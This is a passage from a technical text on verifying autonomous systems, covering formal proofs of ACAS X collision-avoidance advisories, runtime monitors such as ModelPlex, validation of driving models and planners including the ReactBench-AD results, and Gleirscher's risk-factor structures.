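An aircraft encounter has far too many states for a search like the one in GRAVITAS, and aircraft move continuously. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises the pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. Its 16 advisories range from not climbing at more than 2,000 feet per minute to climbing at 2,500 feet per minute or more. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally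 and 100 feet vertically.

ACAS X is a safety system, but it chooses its advice by optimisation. Its designers modelled the encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small penalty for an advisory, because pilots dislike needless alerts. A computer worked backwards through possible futures and stored a score for each advisory at each state on a grid. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between these scores and applies some additional rules to pick the best advisory.

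Suppose a near mid-air collision scores −10,000 and an advisory scores −1. The optimised table will then recommend no advisory whenever issuing one would lower the predicted chance of a near mid-air collision by less than one in 10,000. If the process model underestimates the danger, ACAS X may issue an advisory too late, just as the planner in the earlier example squeezed past the parked lorry.

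Engineers test the table by simulating many encounters between aircraft. They generate these encounters from encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft fly when they come near each other. To build the models, engineers use radar tracks to measure how often aircraft have particular combinations of altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate, and how those quantities change from moment to moment. The simulated encounters reproduce these frequencies. Such simulations can be very detailed, but Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) that they cover only a finite number of encounters and guarantee nothing about the rest.

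Jeannin and colleagues built a model independent of the optimisation. Other researchers had applied model checking to the Markov decision process itself, so their results relied on its assumptions, including the coarse grid, and they would have had to repeat the analysis for each new version of the table.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

The separate model is a hybrid system that treats the advisories as discrete events and uses differential equations to describe the continuous motion of the two aircraft. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near mid-air collision.

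For a climb advisory, they start with the least that a compliant pilot could do, which is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reaches the required climb rate and then hold that rate. With an initial vertical speed *v*, a required speed *u* and an acceleration *a*, the height gained after *t* seconds is

$$H(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while accelerating} \\[4pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

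A pilot who climbs harder than required will be above this path, so another aircraft, the "intruder", is safe if it stays more than 100 feet below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. An intruder above the path may not be safe, because the pilot could climb into it.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. If the pilot responds at once, the advisory is safe as long as it comes more than 5.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the figure becomes 10.6 seconds.

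In the model with a delayed response, the proof must allow for the aircraft accelerating up or down during the delay, within a set limit. If it accelerates downwards at a sixth of *g* for five seconds, it loses 67 feet and is sinking at 27 feet per second when the pilot starts to comply. The advisory must then come at least 18.4 seconds ahead.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses these models, gives the safety theorem in a compact form:

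$$(\text{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow \big[\big((\text{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \text{skip});\ \text{acc};\ \text{motion}\big)^*\big]\ \text{nocol}$$

*L* is the condition for being in the safe region. The square brackets contain a loop. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test *L* or keeps the old one, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. Under the theorem, if the encounter starts in the safe region, no run of this loop, however long, ends in a near mid-air collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved it with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems.

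Each safe region has two equivalent definitions. The one described above refers to every future moment, which made the theorem easier to prove. The other is a set of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for a given state. A further proof established that the two are equivalent. Neither depends on how ACAS X chooses its advisories, so engineers can use the same regions to check a new version of the table.

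### Comparing the table with the proof

In a first comparison, published in 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on states from version 12 of the table. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's advisory did not meet the safety condition. In 11,524 of these states, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

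The ACAS X designers objected that this test was too strict. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often gives a mild instruction such as "do not climb" and strengthens it later if necessary, to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. The first instruction may be unsafe if the pilot follows it forever, but pilots aren't meant to do that. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a "safeable" advisory as one that is already safe or that a later advisory can make safe. This is close to a recoverable set, since an advisory that is not safeable may put the aircraft in a state from which no later advisory can ensure safety.

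The check of version 13 covered all 648 billion states for which the table stores scores and took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and another advisory would have passed. The stricter condition, applied only to states with no previous advisory, produced about 15 billion counterexamples. The safeable condition produced between 32 million and 899 million, or 0.005% to 0.14% of all the states.

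The range is wide because the researchers tried 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot. The table below gives the number of safeable counterexamples, in millions, for the smallest and largest accelerations they allowed before the pilot complies. The delays show when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories.

| Acceleration before complying | 0 s and 1 s | 1 s and 2 s | 3 s and 5 s | 5 s and 7 s |
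| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
| Up to half of *g* | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

With the longest delays, the assumption about acceleration alone changes the number of counterexamples by a factor of 28. Slower pilots are less safe, even though the top row shows fewer counterexamples for them. A state stops being a counterexample when no advisory passes the test, and the number of such states rises along that row from 11.0 to 11.6 billion. The counterexample counts therefore need to be read together with the number of states in which no advisory passes.

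### What the counterexamples meant

Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off will be within 100 feet of the intruder's height when they meet, so the advice causes a near mid-air collision unless a later advisory corrects it. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already working on a correction.

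In another case, a later advisory could not have helped. Both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster, and the table advises the lower aircraft to maintain its descent. ACAS X can request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to get out of the intruder's way. An initial instruction to climb would have resolved the encounter.

Many other counterexamples were less serious. When the researchers ran some from the stricter test through the full system, later advisories often resolved the encounter. Others may be false alarms, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary. The ACAS X developers received short encounters based on the safeable counterexamples to use as stress tests.

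The comparison counts every grid point once, however often aircraft meet that way, so counterexamples in 0.14% of the stored states do not mean that 0.14% of encounters would go wrong. To estimate the risk, engineers would need the frequencies of these states from an encounter model. Simulation estimates how often the system fails in typical traffic, while the comparison with the proof can find failures that the simulated traffic misses.

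Researchers have since trained neural networks to approximate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, because a network needs much less memory. A network has no stored states to check one by one, and its advice may differ from the table's at any point. Solvers for neural networks can examine a range of inputs at once, such as every distance between 4,000 and 4,500 feet. They either prove that no input in the range produces a forbidden advisory or return an input that does. Proved safe regions could supply the requirements for this check, since they do not depend on the software that chooses the advisory.

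### Pilots, sensors and other traffic

The theorem assumes that the pilot complies with the collision avoidance system's advice within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. The proof therefore does not cover a pilot who obeys the air traffic controller instead. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Flight records and simulator trials are needed to determine whether real pilots respond within five seconds.

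The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Real sensors have errors, so an aircraft that seems to be just inside a safe region may be outside it. In addition, Jeannin and colleagues checked only the grid points, while ACAS X usually operates between them and interpolates. They therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it. The proof establishes the theorem about the safe regions, but not that ACAS X always stays within them.

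That earlier work also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes part of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In some of its models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it can turn. The paper proves that, from suitable starting conditions, the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near mid-air collision, whatever the intruder does within the limits of the model.

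This result covers more encounters but gives a weaker guarantee for each one. The earlier theorem holds for every way of complying with the advisory, while the game theorem establishes only that some successful manoeuvre exists, which the pilot still has to fly. Cleaveland and colleagues also had to assume a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. An encounter with a fighter jet or small drone that exceeds this limit is still outside the model.

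### How often developers use automated analysis

Model checking is common in research on autonomous robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to them. Of these papers, 130 used model checking and only 18 used theorem proving, the method applied to the ACAS X regions.

The available evidence on industrial practice is older and much more limited. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of developers conducted between April and June 2019. When 37 respondents were asked how they verified and validated their models, automated model analysis made up 10% of their choices, compared with 30% for testing, 24% for simulation and 20% for manual review. For the autonomous components themselves, automated analysis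 was the least used method listed, at 3% of the choices made by 34 respondents.

With so few respondents, one or two more answers would have changed these percentages noticeably. Of the respondents who named their field, 40% worked in the space industry and only 9% in the car industry, so the results are a poor guide to self-driving cars. Practice may also have changed since 2019, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out.

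## How is a process model compared with what happens in the world?

A proof about a planner's decisions applies in the world only to the extent that the planner's process model matches the world, as with the REMUS-100's battery. Engineers can use measurements to check the model's prediction for the next instant, its prediction for the whole period a plan covers, or the action the planner chooses based on the prediction.

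### From a small error to the wrong action

In the earlier cut-in example, the cars are 25 metres apart, the gap is closing at 5 m/s and the automated car brakes gently at 2 m/s². Its process model assumes the other driver will hold a steady speed, but the driver eases off the accelerator and slows at 0.5 m/s².

The one-step prediction error is the difference between the predicted and measured states one time step later. If the model makes ten predictions a second, it places the other car ½ × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025 metres (2.5 millimetres) too far ahead. Almost any accuracy test would pass an error this small.

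To look further ahead, the planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so the error accumulates. The position error reaches 25 centimetres after one second and 4 metres after four, because it grows with the square of the time when the error in acceleration is constant. Random errors partly cancel out. A learned model can accumulate more error than in either case, because its errors may lead it to predict states unlike any in its training data.

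Whether an error of a few metres matters depends on the decision. Suppose the planner accepts any plan that keeps the gap above 10 metres. The model predicts a smallest gap of 18.75 metres and the true figure is 16.7, so gentle braking is acceptable either way. If the other driver slows at 1.2 m/s² instead, the one-step error rises only from 2.5 to 6 millimetres, but the smallest gap is 9.4 metres and the automated car should have braked harder.

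Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are acceptable or which one the planner picks. If *G* lists those facts for a model in state *z* with a set of candidate plans *A*, the test compares the list from a reference model *M* with the list from another model *M′*:

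$$\text{DCE}(M, M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M, z, A) \ne G(M', z, A) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test result depends on the planner as well as the model. A planner that required only a 5-metre gap would have made an acceptable choice in both versions of the cut-in. Planners tend to select plans that look safer than they are, so engineers also have to run the test on the plans that the planner typically selects.

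### What an average can hide

Suppose engineers test two models on 1,000 recorded cut-ins by predicting where the other car will be after two seconds. In 990 of the recordings the driver holds a fairly steady speed, and in the other ten the driver brakes at 6 m/s². Model A assumes a steady speed. It is 0.3 metres out in each of the 990 ordinary cases and ½ × 6 × 2² = 12 metres out in each of the ten others. Model B is cruder and is 1 metre out every time. Model A's average error is

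$$\frac{990 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 12}{1000} \approx 0.42 \text{ metres}$$

On this measure, Model A is more than twice as accurate as Model B. But a planner can allow for Model B's error by keeping an extra metre of space, while Model A gives no warning in the ten cases that could end in a crash.

Squaring the errors before averaging them gives more weight to the large ones. The root-mean-square error is 1.24 metres for Model A and 1 metre for Model B, which reverses the ranking. If five of the 1,000 cases involved hard braking instead of ten, Model A would again have the lower error, at 0.90 metres. Squaring also gives the same weight to a car that is 12 metres closer than predicted as to one that is 12 metres further away, although only the closer car is dangerous.

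Reporting the hazardous cases separately is safer. Wang and colleagues recommend separate results for near-collisions, moments of contact and each forecast length. They recommend reporting calibration the same way, because a model whose probabilities are right on average can still be badly overconfident in rare, dangerous states.

### A driver model that crashed

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) showed how much a plausible process model could differ from real traffic. An interaction-aware planner predicts how other drivers will respond to its own car's moves, so its process model has to include a model of a driver. Researchers had mostly demonstrated such planners in simple simulations, where the simulated drivers often followed an untested model too.

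Siebinga and colleagues tested a model, copied from a 2018 planner, in which a driver maximises a reward. The reward depends on keeping to a preferred speed, staying near the middle of the lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a recorded drive how much weight the driver gave to each of these.

The recordings, made by drones above German motorways, contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them, leaving 3,279 modelled drivers. The researchers then placed each modelled driver in the situation it had been fitted to, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move, which made the test about as favourable as it could be.

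All the human drivers had changed lane safely. Of the modelled drivers, 40.2% changed lane, 18.1% stayed behind the car in front, 26.7% collided with another vehicle and 15.0% left the road.

Many of the collisions had the same cause. The model represents a driver's wish to avoid other cars as a fixed-size penalty zone around each car. When a human driver moved into a busy left lane, their car entered one of these zones, and the fitting procedure could account for this only by giving collision avoidance a low weight. With these weights, the modelled driver gained nothing by changing lane, so it stayed where it was and ran into the vehicle ahead.

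A test based on distance alone could have missed some of these failures, since a small sideways error is enough to make a car hit a vehicle in the next lane. Siebinga and colleagues therefore first classified what each modelled driver did, then examined how the successful ones did it. Even the modelled drivers that changed lane left an average time gap of only 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans, and they closed in on it much faster.

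A planner using this model might accelerate because it wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, or hold back because it predicts that other drivers will be more aggressive than they are. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner, so they measured errors in its predictions, not in a planner's decisions. Their version also had a horizon of only 0.2 seconds, because they took the number of time steps from the original model and the length of each step from the drone recordings. Few lane changes benefit the driver within 0.2 seconds. The result is strong evidence against the model as they built it, but little evidence about the driver models in current vehicles.

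### Checking the model during operation

Tests on recordings cover only the situations in the recordings. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to continue the comparison while the machine is running. The method starts with a model that has been proved safe and derives from it a formula that the machine can evaluate in every control cycle. As long as the formula holds, the machine's latest behavior is consistent with the model, so the safety proof applies to that behavior.

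Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds *m* litres and currently contains *x*. A controller sets the net flow *f*, in litres per second, and runs again within ε seconds. In simplified form, the derived conditions are

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x_{\text{before}}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x_{\text{now}} = x_{\text{before}} + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

where *t* is the time since the last decision. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller runs every second. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

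- The controller monitor checks the command. A flow of 0.8 litres per second is above the limit of 0.5, so the fallback replaces it.
- The model monitor checks what happened next. A flow of 0.4 should bring the level to 9.9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.95, perhaps because a valve has stuck, the reading doesn't fit the model, even though the tank has not overflowed.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited disturbance. If the true flow may exceed the command by 0.2, a command of 0.4 could bring the level to 10.1 litres, so the monitor permits at most 0.3.

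Like a Simplex monitor, a *ModelPlex* monitor hands control to a fallback. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says that the ModelPlex monitor differs in having a proof of correctness and in checking the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's actions. Frequent alarms from the model monitor also suggest to engineers that the model needs revising.

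Real sensors are noisy, so the equation for the water level must allow for some error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that cannot measure their state exactly. More fundamentally, the guarantee requires a bound on how far the world can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that without one, the monitor can still detect a departure and start the fallback as early as possible, but the fallback is not guaranteed to succeed. The monitor also compares only the quantities in the model, so if a model describes two cars in one lane, its monitor may not detect a pedestrian stepping into the road.

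A simulator is also a model, and it can be inconsistent with the specification it is supposed to represent. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a model of motorway driving safe and used ModelPlex to derive conditions for a neural network that controls the car. The network had learned to drive in a simulator that came with the same written case study. They found that the simulator and the specification were inconsistent. A network can score well in such a simulator by learning to drive under conditions that the specification does not describe. After trying to correct the inconsistencies, Prebet and colleagues still found numerous states in which the trained networks chose unsafe actions.

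### A proof compared with Autoware's behaviour

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and on real vehicles. The study covers the component that follows a planned path by calculating steering and acceleration from a series of target points, each with a position and a speed.

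Autoware's code is too complicated to prove safe directly, so Ishii used a simpler model that permits any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions. The model has one tolerance for position and another for speed. Using KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that a car that meets the conditions stays within a narrow band around an arc to the target, and that if it reaches the target, its speed is within the tolerance. A further proof showed that some sequence of commands would take the car to the target.

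Ishii then checked whether Autoware met the conditions in practice. The system attempted 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a lightweight simulator and in AWSIM, which models vehicle physics in more detail. A script divided the logs into about 2,700 stretches of driving for the lightweight simulator and 2,000 for AWSIM, each ending when the car reached or passed its target point. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

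| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the proof's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

No stretch that met all the conditions missed its target, at these tolerances or any others that Ishii tried. The proof alone does not guarantee this, since it establishes only that a successful sequence of commands exists, so the result is evidence that the conditions are useful in practice. In the table, the proof covers about 84% of the stretches Autoware drove in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more realistic one. With a position tolerance of 5 centimetres, coverage falls to 64% and 44%.

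These percentages leave out the worst runs, the seven tasks in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control failed. The conditions cover only how well the car follows its path, so a car could meet all of them while following a path into an obstacle. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand instead of deriving it automatically, and ran it on logs after each drive. It is fast enough to run in the vehicle, but Ishii has not yet used it to trigger a fallback. All the tests were in simulation, so the study shows how well Autoware fits the proved model, but not how well either fits a real car.

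### Planners with no separate process model

In the examples so far, engineers could compare the process model's predictions with measurements. Many newer planners are single neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path. Any model they contain of how the world responds is spread through the network, so engineers have no list of predicted positions to check. They can still change something in the scene and see whether the planned path changes as it should.

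*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison for six driving models. Four are vision-language-action models, built from networks trained on images and text. The other two are world-action models, built from networks that generate video. Developers hope that this broad training will help the models cope with rare situations.

The researchers inserted a computer-generated pedestrian or car into the vehicle's path in real driving scenes. Each scene has versions with a pedestrian crossing, a pedestrian standing still and a stationary car. They placed the object where the vehicle's front bumper would be in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, and added it to every affected camera view, including earlier frames. The original and edited scenes differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path must come from the object.

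Both paths were scored in the edited scene. The path from the original scene shows what would happen if the model ignored the hazard, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the model's reaction helped. A path was safe if it caused no collision for which the vehicle would be at fault and, where map data allowed the check, stayed within the drivable area.

The test used 3,228 scenes from the NAVSIM dataset and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles (PAI-AV) dataset. NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models ran on both datasets, and the other four models ran only on NAVSIM, the source of their training data. The table gives the percentage of paths that were safe when the hazard was two seconds ahead, the easiest distance in the test.

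| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PAI-AV | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Alpamayo 2 | PAI-AV | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 14.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 18.9% | 23.5% | 32.6% |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
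| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Even in the best case, 62% of the paths were unsafe. The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM, which lacks some of the camera views they normally use and has longer intervals between frames. The other four models did not have this disadvantage, and when they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the vehicle's speed at contact by less than 2 km/h on average.

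The hazards were generally avoidable. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, an obstacle two seconds away is 22 metres ahead, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in less than 8 metres. Some collisions were unavoidable when the object was only half a second away, but excluding them barely changed the results.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the models ignored the objects because they looked artificial. An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The researchers also took 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model. The three models that use a single camera frame produced no safe paths when the vehicle was a second or less away, and safe paths in 23% to 29% of scenes when it was two seconds away. Poor image quality therefore cannot explain most of the failures.

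### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they produce a path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually changed to include the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop. In most cases, the path still did not slow the car enough to avoid a collision.

Theodoridis and colleagues then replaced the text with an instruction to stop immediately. When the hazard was two seconds away, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free paths by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its paths still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, none of the replacement texts changed the share by more than 2.6 points. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that the planner will act correctly, so engineers have to test the path itself.

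The models' text helped explain some failures with stationary cars. It described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2. Alpamayo 1.5 most often generated text about keeping its distance from the car, as though the car were moving. These failures seem to come from a wrong process model, perhaps because cars ahead are usually moving in the training data.

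Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal these problems. ReCogDrive's score on NAVSIM's standard test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 over its three training stages. Over the same stages, in scenes where the vehicle was travelling below 20 km/h, the benefit of its reaction to a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. Like Model A in the cut-in example, it improved on common cases while getting worse on rare ones.

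The researchers gave ReCogDrive a small amount of further training after its second stage, using edited scenes paired with paths that braked for the hazard. They also included scenes where the object stood beside the vehicle's path, so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object. They updated only the part of the network that produces the path. The average benefit of the model's reactions, across all distances and objects, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while its standard score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

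The improvement carried over to new cases. The retrained model had never seen an inserted animal, but the benefit of its reactions to animals rose from almost none to 28 percentage points. In the 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle, the share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, which still left almost half unsafe. In ordinary scenes, fewer than 1% of the model's paths became at least 20% shorter, so the improvement did not come from braking everywhere. Retraining did not change the part of the network that interprets images, so that part probably already contained the information that something was in the way.

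### The limits of scoring one plan

ReactBench-AD scores a single four-second path from each model. A real vehicle follows only the beginning of a path before it plans again, so a planner that reacts weakly at first might brake harder in its next plan. The results for closer hazards suggest waiting is risky. With a standing pedestrian one second away, Alpamayo 1.5 produced safe paths in only 5% of the PAI-AV scenes. But that test assumes the vehicle has not already started to slow down, so it doesn't show what would happen over several plans.

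To find out, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle carries out each decision and the planner receives the new camera images that result. This requires a simulator to generate those images, and the simulator is another model to validate. ReactBench-AD avoids most of that problem by keeping the original images, but it tests only one decision.

The percentages also don't measure how often the system would crash in normal driving, because every edited scene has an obstacle directly ahead, which is rare on the road. The test includes no separate monitor or emergency brake, which might prevent many of these collisions.

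### Comparing choices with an independent reference

ReactBench-AD can evaluate a path because it is easy to check whether the path hits the inserted object. Evaluating a planner's choice between several actions is harder, because a recording shows only what followed the action the vehicle took. It cannot show directly whether braking earlier or changing lanes would have been better.

Wang and colleagues, whose October 2026 review covers learned process models (often called "world models"), recommend a paired comparison. Engineers start from one state and a fixed set of candidate plans. They evaluate every plan twice, in the learned model and in an independent reference, which may be a detailed simulator or a controlled test site. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van that hides a pedestrian:

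| Plan | Value in the learned model | Value in the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at 10 m/s | 9 | −50 |
| Pass at 5 m/s | 7 | 6 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 |

The learned model misses the pedestrian, so the planner chooses to pass at 10 m/s. In the reference this plan causes a collision, and passing at 5 m/s is best. The cost of the mistake is the "selection regret":

$$U_{\text{ref}}(\text{best plan}) - U_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen plan}) = 6 - (-50) = 56$$

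If the learned model had valued stopping at −20, its prediction for that plan would have been very inaccurate, but the regret would be the same because the planner still would not have stopped. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping separate counts of the dangerous plans that the model accepts and the safe plans that it rejects.

The comparison is only as reliable as the simulator used as the reference. If engineers built the simulator from the same recordings as the learned model, both may leave out the pedestrian, and the regret would be zero. A simulator can also generate convincing video in which an obstacle is in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers also check the simulator against physical measurements, for the quantities and forecast lengths that matter to the safety claim. Whether regulators will accept the simulator is a separate question. The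 review found no established protocol for these checks, and its recommendation has yet to be tested across the field.

A planner that ranks its candidate paths perfectly will still choose a dangerous one if all of them are dangerous. ReCogDrive may have had this problem before its further training. Theodoridis and colleagues had it generate 32 paths for each of 300 hazardous scenes. Only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe path that also scored above average under the model's usual training reward. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how often a planner proposes a manoeuvre already known to be safe, and how often it finds no acceptable plan.

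## How is a risk model built and checked for gaps and contradictions?

Engineers can compare a process model with thousands of recorded lane changes, but a risk model mainly describes events that are rare or have never happened. Much of the checking therefore concerns the model's structure, meaning whether its parts agree with one another and with the process model, and which hazards it leaves out. The risk factors in Gleirscher's *Risk Structures* are defined precisely enough for a computer to do part of this checking.

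### The life of a risk factor

A risk factor describes one dangerous event in three phases: inactive, active and mitigated. For example, a factor becomes active when a worker reaches onto a bench where a robot arm is working. It becomes mitigated when the arm stops, and inactive again when the worker has withdrawn and the arm resumes normal work. If the arm moves while the worker's hand is still there, the factor goes from mitigated back to active.

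Some factors can skip the middle phase. In the earlier cut-in, braking until the gap reopens returns the "gap too short" factor directly to inactive. But a car with a leaking battery has to stop somewhere safe and stay there until someone repairs it. A severe injury has no mitigation in the model, and Gleirscher calls such a factor "final". The analysis stops at final factors, but engineers can move that point by adding a mitigation, as they did when they introduced airbags.

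### Two factors, nine states

In a cell with a shared bench and a welder, the "bench" factor is active when the worker's arm and the robot are both at the bench. The "welder" factor is active when the worker is close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are running. Each factor has three phases, so the risk space has 3 × 3 = 9 combined states.

| | Welder inactive | Welder active | Welder mitigated |
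| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bench inactive** | 1. Normal work | 2. Worker near the running welder | 3. Welder danger mitigated |
| **Bench active** | 4. Worker and robot share the bench | 5. Both dangers at once | 6. Bench danger only; welder danger mitigated |
| **Bench mitigated** | 7. Bench danger mitigated | 8. Welder danger only; bench danger mitigated | 9. Both dangers mitigated |

A constraint limits how the states can follow one another. If only one person works in the cell, that person cannot be at the bench and the welder at the same time. The engineer can express this by specifying that each factor "prevents" the other, which removes state 5. The nine states have 30 possible steps between them if each step changes only one factor. The constraint forbids the four steps into state 5, which makes the four steps out of it impossible, so 22 remain.

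Two other common constraints are "requires" and "causes". If σ is the state before a step and σ′ the state after it, Gleirscher defines them as

$$A \text{ requires } B: \quad \sigma'(A) = \text{active} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(B) = \text{active}$$

$$A \text{ causes } B: \quad \big(\sigma(A) = \text{active} \lor \sigma'(A) = \text{active}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma'(B) = \text{active}$$

One risk factor can activate another, as when oil on a robot's fingers makes its grip slippery. A mitigation can also activate a risk factor. For example, a robot that grips an object harder to stop it from slipping may crush it.

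Gleirscher proves that adding a constraint can only remove behaviour from the model, and that the order in which engineers add constraints makes no difference. This makes it practical to build a model gradually, but it also means that a false constraint removes a real danger from the model without warning. For example, if a second worker walks into the cell, state 5 can happen even though the model no longer contains it.

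### Severity as a range

Each risk factor has a severity interval, from the mildest to the worst consequences the analysts expect. The interval for a combined state runs from the lowest to the highest value among its active factors. If the bench factor has a severity of 1 to 4 and the welder factor 3 to 8, state 5 has a severity of 1 to 8.

This rule can understate harm that adds up. Suppose two workers each risk a hand injury rated 3 to 5. The combined interval is still 3 to 5, the same as for one worker. Gleirscher solves this by adding a third factor that the first two cause together, with a higher interval such as 6 to 10.

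The intervals also rank the states. One state counts as safer than another if its interval is lower, or if its interval fits inside the other's. A state rated 6 to 7 therefore ranks as safer than one rated 1 to 8, because its consequences are less uncertain. However, an engineer might reasonably prefer the second state, because it could end in only a very minor injury.

Constraints can expose contradictory severity estimates. If the robot can touch the worker only when they share the bench, the severity range for touching should lie within the range for sharing the bench. A program can flag a model that rates touching at 2 to 9 and sharing the bench at 1 to 4, but the analysts have to work out which estimate is wrong.

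### Four kinds of mismatch

Gleirscher compares the steps that the constraints allow, the steps that the risk factors provide and the steps that the process takes. They can disagree in four ways:

| Mismatch | Disagreement | Example in the cell | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | The constraints allow a step that the factors do not provide | The welder factor goes from inactive to mitigated without ever being active | Remove the step |
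| Violent | The factors provide a step that the constraints forbid | The one-worker model enters state 5 | Remove the step |
| Imperceptible | The process takes a step that the constraints or factors exclude | A second worker reaches onto the bench while the first is near the welder | Keep the step and label it as missing from the risk model |
| Unrealised | The constraints and factors allow a step that the process does not take | The worker returns to the welder through a gate that is always locked | Remove the step |

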